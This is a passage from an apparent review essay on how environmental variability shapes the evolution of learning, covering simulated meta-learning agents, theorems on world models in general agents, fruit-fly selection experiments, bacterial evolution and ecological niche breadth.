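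To measure exploration, they tested the networks in lives where the risky arm's mean was always −1, so every pull of it counted as exploration. The networks fell into the same two regimes as the calculation, and the boundary shifted with lifetime as predicted. The internal activity of a network that had learned to learn settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better. In a network from the other regime, it settled into a single pattern, and the network took the safe arm even when the risky one was better.

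Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with a lifetime of 100 pulls, at settings where the calculation slightly favours learning. The networks differed only in their random starting points. Some explored and learned, while others never pulled the risky arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

They attribute the split to local optima. A local optimum is a solution that any small change makes worse, even though a very different solution might be better. For example, with a lifetime of 100 pulls, a spread of 1.6 and noise with a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives a score of 0 to an agent that never tries the risky arm. On average, one trial pull loses about 0.6 and two lose about 0.2, but six gain about 1.5. Gradient descent takes small steps, so a network that has stopped exploring may have no small step that improves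 its score. It would also have to learn how to use the results of exploring, which it cannot practise until it explores.

A fixed habit is therefore weak evidence that the training environments were too uniform, because the same environments can produce a learner from one starting point and a non-learner from another. Lange and Sprekeler caution against drawing conclusions from averages over many trained networks for this reason. Their result applies more directly to AI training than to evolution, since they used gradient descent. An evolving population contains many variants at once, some of which might already be on the far side of such a gap.

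### Longer lives in a maze

A bandit agent has only two actions, so Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents to move around a six-by-six grid with three hidden rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium reward was in one of five places and the largest in one of 11, both chosen anew for each life. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to its starting corner and could set out again.

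Agents trained with short lifetimes repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with even longer lifetimes searched for the largest. All the agents trained on the same set of mazes, so lifetime determined whether they learned a route or a way of searching.

The agents with longer lives were flexible in other ways. After finding the largest reward, they took a shorter route back to it than the one they had first followed. When too few steps remained to reach it again, they went for the small reward. But every maze had the same three kinds of reward in the same sets of places, so an agent had to find out which arrangement it was in but never had to discover a new kind of solution.

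The learned strategies also transferred poorly to other lifetimes. The more the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime, the less reward the agents earned per step. Lange and Sprekeler see a problem here for robotics. Engineers might train a robot over short periods so that it adapts quickly, before it damages itself, but short periods favour fixed habits or too little exploration.

### Evolving how fast to learn

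Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, studied agents whose environment changed during their lives, unlike the bandit's arms, which stayed fixed. Their simplest agent predicts the value of each meal from its ingredients, some of which are nourishing and some poisonous. After each meal, it receives noisy feedback about the true value and can adjust its weights. The ingredients switch at random between two sets of values. The distance between the sets is 0 when they are identical and 1 when every value reverses.

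The agents evolved by a genetic algorithm, which copied the best 10% of each generation and filled the remaining places with mutated copies of them. One of the evolving traits was the learning rate, or how far each meal shifted the agent's weights. Higher rates evolved when the two sets of values were further apart, and lower rates evolved when the feedback was noisier. When the sets were similar and the feedback was poor, the rate fell to about zero, and the agents kept the average of the two sets for life.

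The learning rate that evolved also depended on how often the values switched. When switches were very rare, the rate was low, because the agents had time to approach the right values slowly and accurately. As switches became more frequent, the rate rose to a peak and then fell to zero. This matches Stephens's argument that learning needs some regularity within a lifetime, although the learner here starts from a neutral average instead of an inherited preference.

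Evolution also shaped the learning rule itself, which had eight adjustable terms. In the prediction task, nearly all the terms shrank to zero and left a simple error correction:

change in weight = learning rate × amount of ingredient × (true value − predicted value)

When Giannakakis and colleagues had the agents decide whether to eat each meal instead of predicting its value, a different learning rule evolved. The learning rate still responded to the environment in much the same way.

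A second experiment placed this network inside agents that searched for food, with another network controlling their movement. The learning rate again rose with the distance between the sets of values and fell as switches became more frequent, but without the initial rise seen in the first experiment. Giannakakis and colleagues suggest that this rise was missing because the agents found too little food or lived too briefly, and they say more data would be needed to settle the question.

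Many of these agents had learned to give high scores to poison and low scores to nourishing food. They foraged just as well, because their movement networks had evolved to head for food with low scores. The information an agent needs can therefore look wrong to an observer who examines only one part of the agent.

### Variation across places

In other simulations, variation across places favours breadth even without change over time. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022), in *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, simulated populations spread over up to 100 niches with slightly different conditions. Each individual inherits a preferred condition, a range of conditions it can tolerate and a mutation rate. A wider range lowers its fitness at the preferred condition. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier call the width of this range plasticity, but individuals do not adjust or learn, so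 it is closer to a generalist's tolerance. They call the mutation rate evolvability because it affects how fast a lineage can follow a changing climate by adaptive tracking.

In a stable climate with a single niche, tolerance shrank almost to nothing, which fits the usual argument that broad tolerance has drawbacks. With many niches and a poor climate that supported few individuals, broad tolerance persisted. Individuals competed only within each niche, so one that could survive in several had several chances to reproduce. When Nisioti and Moulin-Frier made the whole population compete together, tolerance became very narrow even with 100 niches. The mutation rate stayed close to zero in every stable environment.

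When the climate rose and fell in a regular cycle, populations in 100 niches survived small swings at any speed. They survived medium swings only when the change was slow, and they died out when swings were large and rapid. In a run with large, slow swings, the population kept a broad tolerance and a high mutation rate, and both peaked whenever the climate shifted. Survival and evolution therefore depended on the number of distinct conditions and the rules of competition, as well as on how much the climate changed.

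In *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025) kept the overall environment fixed but randomly placed each individual in one of many small environments every generation. The simulated genotypes included specialists, which had higher average fitness, and generalists, which had lower but steadier fitness because they relied on features common to all the small environments.

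Independent luck of this kind largely cancels out within a lineage, but in a finite population the cancelling is incomplete. Ferretti and colleagues show that the population behaves roughly as if it had only

N/(1 + V/f²)

members, where N is its actual size, f is average fitness and V is the average variance in fitness across the small environments. A more variable population therefore drifts more at random, and it tends to spend longer in states dominated by genotypes with steady fitness. In simulations with 128 individuals, generalists became noticeably more common than in a population that always met the average environment. The effect was clearest at intermediate population sizes.

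An example from the same paper shows why it matters whether selection or training acts on each environment separately or only on their average. Suppose every environment contains the same weak clue, of strength 2, and a strong clue of its own, of strength 5. A rule that relies equally on the strong clues from two training environments scores about 3.5 in both, while a rule that relies on the weak clue scores 2. In a third environment with a new strong clue, the first rule scores 0 and the second still scores 2. Ferretti and colleagues argue that training on small batches, each from a single environment, pushes a system towards the shared clue, whereas mixing the environments in every batch hides the differences between them. They simulated evolving populations, so the extension to AI is an analogy that still needs a direct test.

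### What an agent must know to succeed broadly

These simulations show what evolves or emerges in particular small worlds. Two theorems instead establish what an agent that succeeds broadly must have learned, whatever its design or training.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that does well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of interfering with one of them. They measure success by regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible.

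Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. An observer presents the agent with different mixtures of changes and notes the mixtures at which its best decision switches. The observer can work out the causal links and their probabilities from these switching points. The recovered model is exact if the agent is optimal, but if the agent has a little regret, the errors grow in proportion to it and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

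The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment and random mixtures of those changes. The observer must know what the agent is rewarded for, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment, which fits diagnosis better than navigation. Richens and Everitt expect that the last assumption could be dropped, and that agents able to handle fewer changes would still have part of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because coping with an unknown change requires at least as much knowledge.

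In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goals. A goal may have several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or offer a choice between such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can fully observe them and get from any one to any other, and the effects of its actions never change.

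If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.5 and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 0.25 for an n of 10 and at most about 0.075 for an n of 100. An agent that can pursue longer goals must have more accurate information about its environment.

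A sticky door that opens on 70% of tries illustrates the extraction method. An observer offers the agent a choice between two goals for ten tries: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The better bet is "more than 6" when r is 6, but "at most 7" when r is 7. The observer learns roughly how often the door opens by raising r and noting when the agent switches goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only immediate outcomes. To choose between two doors, it has to know which one opens more often, but not how often each opens. Goals with several steps create the need for a model, which supports Ngo's suggestion that long time horizons create a pressure separate from that of a wide range of environments.

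To test the method, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had low average error. The error fell as the agents became competent at longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents cannot fully observe. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires a δ below one half.

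### From broad success back to broad training

The theorems suggest that the number of tasks is a poor measure of training breadth. Richens and colleagues state their result for all goals of up to n steps, but their proof uses only a small family of n goals in one environment. A few well-chosen tasks may therefore require more knowledge of the world than many easy ones.

Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, if a barometer reading and the weather always change together, an agent can often plan well without knowing which causes which. But if someone tampers with the barometer, the agent needs to know that the reading does not cause the weather.

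Richens and colleagues go further and suggest that their theorem could remove the need for theories in which uncertain resources or complex social lives drove the evolution of advanced cognition. An animal that had to succeed at simple navigation on the first try, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a world model anyway. But the theorem covers only what competence requires. It doesn't show which environments favour competence, or why some lineages faced such demands and others did not. The mayflies in the first section, for example, relied on one dependable cue for most of their history.

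The theorems show an incentive to learn a causal model, but Richens and Everitt acknowledge that this does not guarantee that AI training will produce one, and training cannot do so if the data fit several causal models equally well. The bandit networks that never explored also failed to learn despite having an incentive to.

The theorems also do not show how the agent stores its knowledge. *World model* often means a separate component that predicts what will happen, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and that even a policy can implicitly contain a model. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains the information. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet their conditions, so their theorem does not distinguish an agent that plans from one that looks up stored responses.

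### Why a world model is not a goal

A world model describes what would follow from each action, but it does not determine which outcome an agent will pursue. In the 2025 theorem, someone supplies the goal, and the agent has to do well whatever the goal is. The observer then recovers the effects of actions from the supplied goals and the agent's choices. The theorem does not show what the agent would pursue without a supplied goal, or whether it would pursue anything.

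Richens and colleagues compare this with two more familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Each problem requires two of these to find the third, so a world model alone is not enough to identify a goal.

The 2024 theorem fixes the reward in advance, but the causal model it recovers would be equally useful to an agent with the opposite reward. In the maze that Hubinger and colleagues imagine, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects could have the same accurate map. Evidence that broad training had produced the map would be a reason to expect skilful navigation in a new maze, but it would not show whether the agent would head for doors or red objects.

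## Selection experiments on living populations

In experimental evolution, researchers keep populations of a living species under chosen conditions for many generations and measure what changes. Because the researchers set the environment first, a change shared by several separate populations is very likely a response to it. Mery (2003) explains in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* that comparisons of existing species are weaker evidence. They don't reveal the process that produced a pattern, and species that differ in learning usually differ in many other ways. A bird species that learns well and lives in a variable habitat may have evolved that ability there, or it may have moved in because it could already learn well.

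The method also differs from selective breeding. A breeder who keeps only the best learners will get better learners even if learning harms the animals in other ways. In experimental evolution, learning spreads only if it helps animals leave more offspring overall, after counting any harm it does.

### Fruit flies and a bitter taste

In an experiment of this kind published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki set up eight selected and eight control populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, all descended from about 2,000 flies caught in Basel. In each generation, 150 flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies given to the selected populations contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Mery and Kawecki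 then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter.

The right fruit alternated between orange and pineapple each generation, so a fly could not inherit the right choice, but it could remember which fruit had tasted bad. The control populations went through the same alternation but never encountered quinine, so they had no cue to which fruit was right.

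At the start, the bitter taste had no detectable effect on where flies laid their eggs later. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies consistently laid more eggs on the right fruit than the controls. Mery estimates that by the twenty-third generation, learning gave them a 15% advantage in geometric mean fitness, other things being equal. This required only a modest change in behaviour. Flies with no training laid about 58% of their eggs on orange, so over the two kinds of generation the geometric mean of their share on the right fruit was about 49%. A 15% gain raises this to about 57%.

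In further tests, the selected flies learned faster than the controls. They changed their choice after a single 45-minute session with a bitter jelly, while the controls needed a total of 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. After 315 minutes the two groups chose almost identically. The selected flies also remembered for longer. They still avoided the bitter fruit three hours after training, when the controls no longer had a detectable preference. Selection had not changed their sensitivity to the fruits or their untrained preference for orange.

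Alternation alone did not improve learning in the controls. This agrees with the simulations by Botero and colleagues, in which a regular cycle was of little use to organisms without a cue. But every population in this comparison faced alternation, so the comparison can't show whether alternation was necessary.

### When the right choice never changes

Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested that directly in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*. They ran four more regimes alongside the first experiment, each starting with eight populations. Orange was the right fruit in every generation in two of the regimes, and pineapple was in the other two. For each fruit, one regime included the bitter taste as a learning cue and one did not.

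In Stephens's model, a constant environment favours an inherited preference, yet learning evolved in both regimes that included the lesson. The populations selected for pineapple responded to training by generation 23. Those selected for orange showed no clear response at generation 23 but did by generation 46. Without the lesson, neither regime produced detectable learning.

| | Bitter taste marks the wrong fruit | No bitter taste |
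|---|---|---|
| Right fruit alternates | Learning improved | No detectable learning |
| Right fruit stays the same | Learning improved, but less consistently | No detectable learning |

Together, the two experiments suggest that a reliable lesson was decisive, whether or not the environment changed. One reason is that the inherited preferences were still poor. After 46 generations, the surviving populations selected for pineapple without a lesson laid only 41–43% of their eggs on it, about the same as at the start. Learning can remain useful in a constant environment while inherited preferences are poor, as an earlier model by the biologist Daniel Papaj had predicted. If the preference had approached 100%, the advantage of learning should have disappeared.

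The opportunity to learn also slowed the evolution of an inherited preference for orange and accelerated the evolution of one for pineapple, which reached 45–52%. Kawecki offers a tentative explanation in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. Experience should change behaviour most in flies with no strong preference, because they sample both fruits. The flies began with a mild preference for orange, so when orange was right, learning helped those with a weaker preference for it catch up, which weakened selection on the inherited preference. When pineapple was right, learning gave the most help to the flies that already disliked it least, which strengthened selection.

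The evidence has some gaps. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 killed 14 of the 39 populations in the 2004 experiment, including its controls, and left others small for a time. The pineapple populations had trained in every generation to avoid orange, yet in the final test period they responded only to training against pineapple, which Mery and Kawecki could not explain.

### What better learning cost

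If selection can produce better learners within a few dozen generations, the flies' wild ancestors must already have carried the necessary genetic variation. Drawbacks of better learning may explain why natural selection had not already produced such learners in the wild.

To test whether better learning had a drawback, Mery and Kawecki raised larvae from the 2002 experiment's populations on plentiful or scarce yeast. They put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten from a white-eyed laboratory strain and counted the survivors. With plenty of yeast, the selected and control larvae did equally well. When yeast was scarce, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials and selected flies about 55% in theirs, according to Kawecki. Inbreeding was probably not the reason, since crosses between the selected populations did no better. The larvae had not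 yet learned anything about fruit, so the disadvantage came with the ability to learn itself.

The selected flies also aged faster. Females' lives were 15% shorter than those of controls, and males' were 10% shorter. Conversely, flies selected in other experiments for slow ageing, or for growing on very poor food, were worse learners. But the flies selected for learning laid as many eggs as the controls when young, and Kawecki reports no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites that attack larvae.

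Using the ability to learn also harmed the flies. Mery and Kawecki (2004) put five of the selected populations through 12 consecutive 48-hour cycles in which the training kept alternating. Flies that repeatedly had to learn laid fewer eggs than similar flies with nothing to learn, and their learning got worse. Mery suggests that very frequent change within a lifetime might therefore select against learning. In Stephens's model, rapid change selects against learning for a different reason, because it makes experience out of date.

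The opportunity to use learning also affects how it evolves. Kawecki describes an experiment on male flies, which learn to recognise females that will not mate. In some populations the sexes mixed for two weeks in every generation, and in others for only 18 hours. After 21 generations, males from the two-week populations were better at this task. Lange and Sprekeler's simulated agents likewise learned more when they had longer to use what they found out. However, keeping flies together for two weeks instead of 18 hours changes much more than the time for learning.

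### Reliable experience and a constant best choice

In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, experience was always a reliable guide to the best choice. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, independently varied how reliable experience was and how constant the best choice was.

A comparison with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose one of two actions is best in a share f of cases, where f is at least half, and experience indicates the best action in a share r. A fly that always takes the commoner option is right with frequency f. A fly that follows its experience is right with frequency r. If learning costs nothing, it is favoured only when

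r > f

If one action is best 60% of the time and experience is right 55% of the time, the fly should ignore its experience, even though the environment is highly variable. It should learn in an environment that hardly varies, where one action is best 90% of the time, if experience is right 95% of the time. If learning itself reduces the fly's fitness, experience must be more reliable in both cases to be worth learning from.

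Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, reports an experiment in which fruit flies evolved for 30 generations under different combinations of change and reliability. The interaction between these factors determined whether learning or non-learning evolved, so the outcome could not be predicted only from how often the best choice changed.

The same comparison helps explain the results in the populations whose right fruit never changed. In a perfectly constant environment, f is 1 for a fly with the ideal inherited preference, but no such fly existed, so learning only had to do better than the preferences the flies actually had.

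Few other experiments can check these results. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* describes the literature that directly tests the evolution of learning as still small, and notes that definitions of change differ markedly between models. The evolved flies from Dunlap's laboratory can't be tested further because the laboratory lost them in the pandemic shutdown, according to Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition*.

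### Better learners in general, or only about some cues?

Mery and Kawecki's selected flies also did better on tasks other than choosing between orange and pineapple. They learned to avoid apple or tomato jelly, which neither they nor their ancestors had met during the experiment, and the control flies did not. Kawecki describes a test less like the original task, in which flies smelled an odour while a machine shook them violently, then chose between that odour and another. The selected flies were better at avoiding the odour paired with shaking. With repeated, spaced training, they also remembered the connection better after 24 hours, although selection had required them to remember for only about six hours.

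In the jelly test, a fly discovers the bitterness through its own actions, whereas in the shaking test it is simply shaken in its tube. Psychologists often treat these as separate kinds of learning, but selection on one improved the other, so Kawecki concludes that evolution had acted on a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences. Mery also mentions unpublished tests in which the flies learned better from a sugar reward.

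Learning can be much more selective. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling reported that rats learned to avoid a sweet drink if it was followed by sickness, but not if it was followed by an electric shock to the feet. This bias fits conditions in nature, where food often causes sickness but rarely causes foot pain. Biologists call this readiness to learn some connections more easily than others prepared learning.

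In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested whether the reliability of different cues could produce this kind of bias. They paired a bad taste with colours or odours, as *Origins of Knowledge* describes. Dunlap-Lehtilä used every combination of reliable and unreliable colours and odours. After 40 generations, flies from populations where odours had been reliable learned better about odours than about colours, and the reverse was true where colours had been reliable.

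The two sets of results are compatible. Mery and Kawecki's flies laid their eggs in the dark, so selection could not favour learning about colours, and the later shaking test again used odours as the cue. The flies' improved learning about odours extended to new kinds of unpleasantness, but no result from those experiments shows that they would also have learned better about colours. In Dunlap and Stephens's experiment, a fly could do badly by relying on the wrong sense, so selection favoured separating learning about odours from learning about colours.

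A bias like this can still arise from a general learning mechanism. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* argues that evolution can adjust how fast an animal learns and how long it remembers without changing the basic mechanism of association. On that view, selection on a narrow task may improve learning broadly if it changes settings that other tasks also depend on. Selection on a wide range of tasks may also produce biases if some cues are more reliable than others. But all these flies, like the learners in the models, chose between options that researchers had provided.

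### Fluctuating temperatures

Many selection experiments vary temperature or another physical condition, and populations probably respond through changes in physiology rather than learning. These experiments test whether variation produces flexibility of any kind.

Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, kept nine populations of *Drosophila melanogaster* for 11 generations, three in each of three regimes. One regime stayed at 27 °C. Another followed a daily cycle between 21 and 33 °C, changing every three hours. The third used the same temperatures for the same lengths of time, but the researchers shuffled their order every Monday and repeated the new order daily for the rest of the week.

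Vinton and colleagues tested the flies at five constant temperatures in two ways. In one test, they used flies straight from their regime, so the results reflected both genetic change and any effects of the parents' conditions. In the other, they first raised the flies at 27 °C for two generations to leave only the genetic differences.

In the genetic test, flies from the daily cycle started out with higher mortality than flies from the constant regime but improved over the generations. The published estimates imply that by generation 10 their risk of dying at any given age was about 24% lower. Flies from the shuffled regime showed no such gain, and they laid about 25% fewer eggs than flies from the constant regime. The regimes' apparent effects were quite different in the test without the two generations at 27 °C. There, the daily-cycle flies did not live longer and the shuffled flies did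 not lay fewer eggs, but the shuffled flies had a mortality risk about 21% higher than that of the constant-regime flies.

Plasticity did not evolve in either test. Flies from all three regimes responded to warmer or cooler test temperatures in much the same way, and only their average survival and egg-laying differed. Predictability still affected which traits evolved.

The result needs some caution. Each regime had only three populations, and Vinton and colleagues pooled the flies from all three after finding no significant differences between populations, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Their stock had also lived at a steady 25 °C for decades, so it may have had little variation in plasticity for selection to act on. The shuffled regime was more predictable than its name implies, because the same sequence repeated every day for a week. Tests at constant temperatures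 also could not show whether flies from the daily cycle had evolved to anticipate the next change.

Vinton and colleagues suggest that laying fewer eggs could be a form of bet-hedging. It could equally be a trade-off for maintaining defences against heat and cold, or a sign that random variation prevented the flies from adapting well. To show bet-hedging, an experiment would have to find that flies laying fewer eggs on average also had steadier reproductive success across generations.

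Clearer evidence of bet-hedging comes from bacteria. In 2009 Hubertus Beaumont, Paul Rainey and colleagues reported an experiment in which the environment kept favouring new forms of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Most of the 12 populations kept adapting through new mutations, but two evolved a genotype that switched randomly between forms, so some of its descendants always suited the next round.

Variation can also reduce plasticity. Vinton and colleagues cite experiments on *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga that tolerates very salty water, in which less predictable conditions led to weaker plastic responses. This is consistent with the models of unreliable cues. In an experiment on predictable and unpredictable variation in another fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*, the level of plasticity did not change.

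### Microbes in environments they had never met

Microbes reproduce fast enough for researchers to follow hundreds of generations, so experiments on them can test whether varied conditions produce generalists. In a 2002 review of such experiments, the evolutionary biologist Rees Kassen found that the range of conditions a population copes with tends to match the variation it has experienced. Populations usually evolved into specialists in constant conditions and into generalists when conditions changed over time.

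That finding concerns conditions the population has experienced before. In 2015 Shraddha Karve and colleagues tested bacteria in unfamiliar ones. They grew populations of *Escherichia coli* in broth and randomly changed its acidity, salt and hydrogen peroxide levels every day. After about 170 generations, the populations had not become fitter under any of these three stresses, but they did better than the controls in four new environments.

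Karve and colleagues found that the bacteria had become better at pumping unwanted substances out of their cells. The pumps that do this can expel many kinds of toxin, including antibiotics that the population has never encountered. A higher mutation rate could also have explained the result, because it would let the bacteria adapt faster to anything new, but there was no sign of one.

A longer experiment by the same group, published in 2016, ran for about 900 generations and compared these conditions with constant exposure to a single stress. The bacteria with the varied history grew faster on average across the selection environments, and their growth varied less from one environment to another. Bacteria that had faced only one stress often did badly under the others, a trade-off that the varied populations largely avoided. This was not bet-hedging, which sacrifices some average growth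 for steadier growth.

Variety therefore did help the bacteria in environments they had never encountered, but through a broadly useful pump rather than learning. The pump works on a new toxin because the toxin resembles what it already expels, at least in being something a pump can remove. It would presumably do little to help a bacterium facing an unfamiliar food.

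## Generalist and specialist species in nature

Karve and colleagues exposed bacteria to changing stresses, and the bacteria became generalists without becoming better learners. The same may be true of many wild species. Judging whether a species' breadth reflects flexible problem-solving requires knowing what kind of breadth it has and how its members achieve it.

### Measuring niche breadth

A species' niche is the set of conditions and resources that allow its populations to persist, and niche breadth is the range or variety within that set. *Evolution of Ecological Niche Breadth* (Sexton, Montiel and colleagues, 2017) describes four ways to measure niche breadth. Ecologists can count the foods or habitats a species uses, compare the places where it lives with climate records, or count the other species it lives alongside. They can also place individuals in different conditions and measure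 how well they do.

The last method most directly tests what a species could tolerate. The others mostly show where it lives and what it eats now, which may be a much narrower range. A plant found only on dry hillsides might grow well in a wet valley if taller plants did not shade it out.

A simple count also gives a food that an animal ate once the same weight as its staple diet. An index devised by Levins avoids this:

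B = 1/Σp²

where p is the share of each food in the diet, and Σ means that the squared shares are added together. A bird that eats four foods equally has a breadth of 4. If one food makes up 85% of its diet and the other three make up 5% each, its breadth is only about 1.4. *The role of dispersal mode and habitat specialization for metacommunity structure* applies the index to 22 kinds of beach invertebrate, using the share of each kind found at each site. The values ran from 1 to 11.71 with no obvious dividing line, so the researchers arbitrarily called the lower half specialists and the upper half generalists.

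An animal's diet can also change with age. As largemouth bass grow, they move from plankton to insect larvae and then to fish. Carscadden, Emery and colleagues (2020), in *Niche Breadth*, point out that such an animal can be a specialist at every stage of life and still have a broad diet over its lifetime.

A species can also be broad on one measure and narrow on another. *Specialists, generalists and the shape of the ecological niche in fungi* describes the California thrasher, a bird that prefers warm, moist places but eats a great variety of foods. In amphibians and reptiles, by contrast, species that live across a wide range of temperatures also tend to live across a wide range of rainfall. But *Geometry and evolution of the ecological niche in plant-associated microbes* reports no correlation between the variety of plants a microbe infects and the range of temperatures it tolerates.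 Calling a species a generalist therefore means little unless we specify whether we are measuring its range of foods, habitats or climates.

### Four routes to breadth

Broad physiological tolerance is the simplest way to be a generalist, because the organism does not have to identify the conditions and choose a response. Carscadden and colleagues report that mature plants of *Polygonum pensylvanicum*, a North American wildflower, tolerate a wider range of soil moisture than their seedlings do.

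A population can also be broad because its members differ. Bolnick, Svanbäck and colleagues (2003), in *The Ecology of Individuals*, define an individual specialist as one whose niche is much narrower than its population's for reasons other than age, sex or membership of a distinct physical type. They use a formula that divides a population's total niche width into two parts:

total width = average variation within individuals + variation between individuals

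The Cocos finch, which lives on one Pacific island, is a generalist species, but each bird uses a limited range of resources. Differences between individuals account for 49.4% of the total variety in feeding behaviour, and these differences are not related to body form. In one population of the lizard *Anolis shrevei*, differences between individuals account for only 1.4% of the variation in prey size, so each lizard is nearly as much of a generalist as the population.

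Bolnick and colleagues found evidence of individual specialisation in 93 species. *The ecological causes of individual specialisation* (Araújo, Bolnick and Layman, 2011) put the total at 189. Across 78 measurements, an individual's niche was on average 66% as broad as its population's. That average probably overstates specialisation, since researchers are less likely to publish studies that find none. A single sample of stomach contents can also exaggerate it, because a fish that has just fed on a swarm of one kind of prey may look like a specialist.

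Individual specialists may still be good learners. Oystercatchers feed by methods such as probing mud for worms or hammering open shellfish, and each bird masters only a few. Learning helps make each bird a specialist, while the population uses many methods because different birds learn different ones. A population's diet can also broaden quickly. In an experiment described by Araújo and colleagues, crowding sticklebacks in small enclosures widened the population's diet within two weeks, mainly by increasing the differences between fish.

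In the third route, one individual has several ready-made responses and switches between them. Bolnick and colleagues describe how yellow-rumped warblers adjust their digestive enzymes to their current diet. At any moment a warbler digests some foods better than others, but over a season it can use several kinds. This plasticity works only for foods that the bird's digestive system can already handle. Behaviour can follow the same pattern. *Rethinking raptors* suggests that many of the foraging methods of caracaras, a group of falcon relatives, are typical of the species and adapted to particular circumstances.

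The same birds also illustrate the fourth route, flexible behaviour. Wild striated caracaras quickly solved unfamiliar food-extraction tasks and remembered the solutions years later, without rewarded practice in between. In *Innovative foraging behaviour in birds*, Overington, Cauchard and colleagues gave 36 wild-caught Carib grackles a new problem, and 20 solved it.

Only this fourth route resembles the cockatoos' success with locks. A tolerant plant or a warbler with adjustable enzymes can cope with new conditions only if they are close enough to what its body already handles. A population of specialists may contain a few members suited to a new food, but they may still be unable to work out how to get at it. Species often combine these routes, so a flexible bird may also have a tolerant gut.

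### Must a generalist do worse?

Levins's models assumed that a generalist does worse than a specialist in the specialist's own conditions. Field evidence for this trade-off is mixed.

Some of the best support comes from animals that have to learn to handle their food. Bolnick and colleagues report that bluegill sunfish became four times as efficient at catching one kind of prey over six to eight feeding trials. Cabbage butterflies that had learned to draw nectar from one flower became less efficient after they encountered a second. When researchers introduced bluegills to a pond, most fish soon specialised in feeding either near the bottom or in open water. The 10–30% that remained generalists seemed to eat less.

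Breeding success sometimes follows the same pattern. Pigeon guillemots that took more than half their catch from one species of fish raised more young than generalists did. Western gulls that specialised in fish had higher lifetime reproductive success than both generalists and gulls that specialised in refuse, so the advantage may have come from eating fish rather than from specialising.

Another weakness of these comparisons is that generalists may be weaker competitors to begin with. Among striped surfperch, dominant fish defend the best prey, and weaker fish have to eat whatever is left, which makes some of them generalists. These generalists would do worse even if a broad diet were harmless. To show that a broad diet lowers performance, an experiment would have to compare animals that differ only in how broadly they feed.

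Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* compares wasps within three colonies. In two of them, the more specialised wasps made fewer foraging trips per day, and in one of these, their trips were also longer. The third colony showed no clear difference in either. Specialists had no advantage, though the effects were small, with specialisation accounting for only about 2–3% of the variation in the number of trips.

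*Generalist camouflage can be more successful than microhabitat specialisation in natural environments* reports an online experiment in which people searched for model hares. Some hares matched one part of the habitat, such as bracken or leaf litter, and others had a generalist colour. At any given moment, a searcher was about 32% less likely to find a generalist than a specialist. None of the four specialist colours did better overall, though a bracken-coloured hare might still have been the hardest to find among bracken.

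Microbes are a third example. *A social niche breadth score reveals niche range strategies* classifies microbes as generalists if they live in many different kinds of microbial community. It reports that generalists tend to be more abundant than specialists within a community. They also grow faster, which suggests that many are opportunists that multiply when food is plentiful. Their abundance at such times does not show that they use a specialist's main food as efficiently as the specialist does.

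Sexton and colleagues conclude from their review that trade-offs between breadth and performance may not be a common cause of narrow niches, which seems fair. Learning to handle several foods can reduce efficiency, at least for a while, but the evidence does not support the claim that every generalist is mediocre.

### Why specialists persist

*Reconsidering the Specialist-Generalist Paradigm in Niche Breadth Dynamics* describes the usual expectation that stable or uniform environments favour specialists, while unstable or varied ones favour generalists. However, an animal that can choose where to live or what to eat does not have to deal with all the variety around it.

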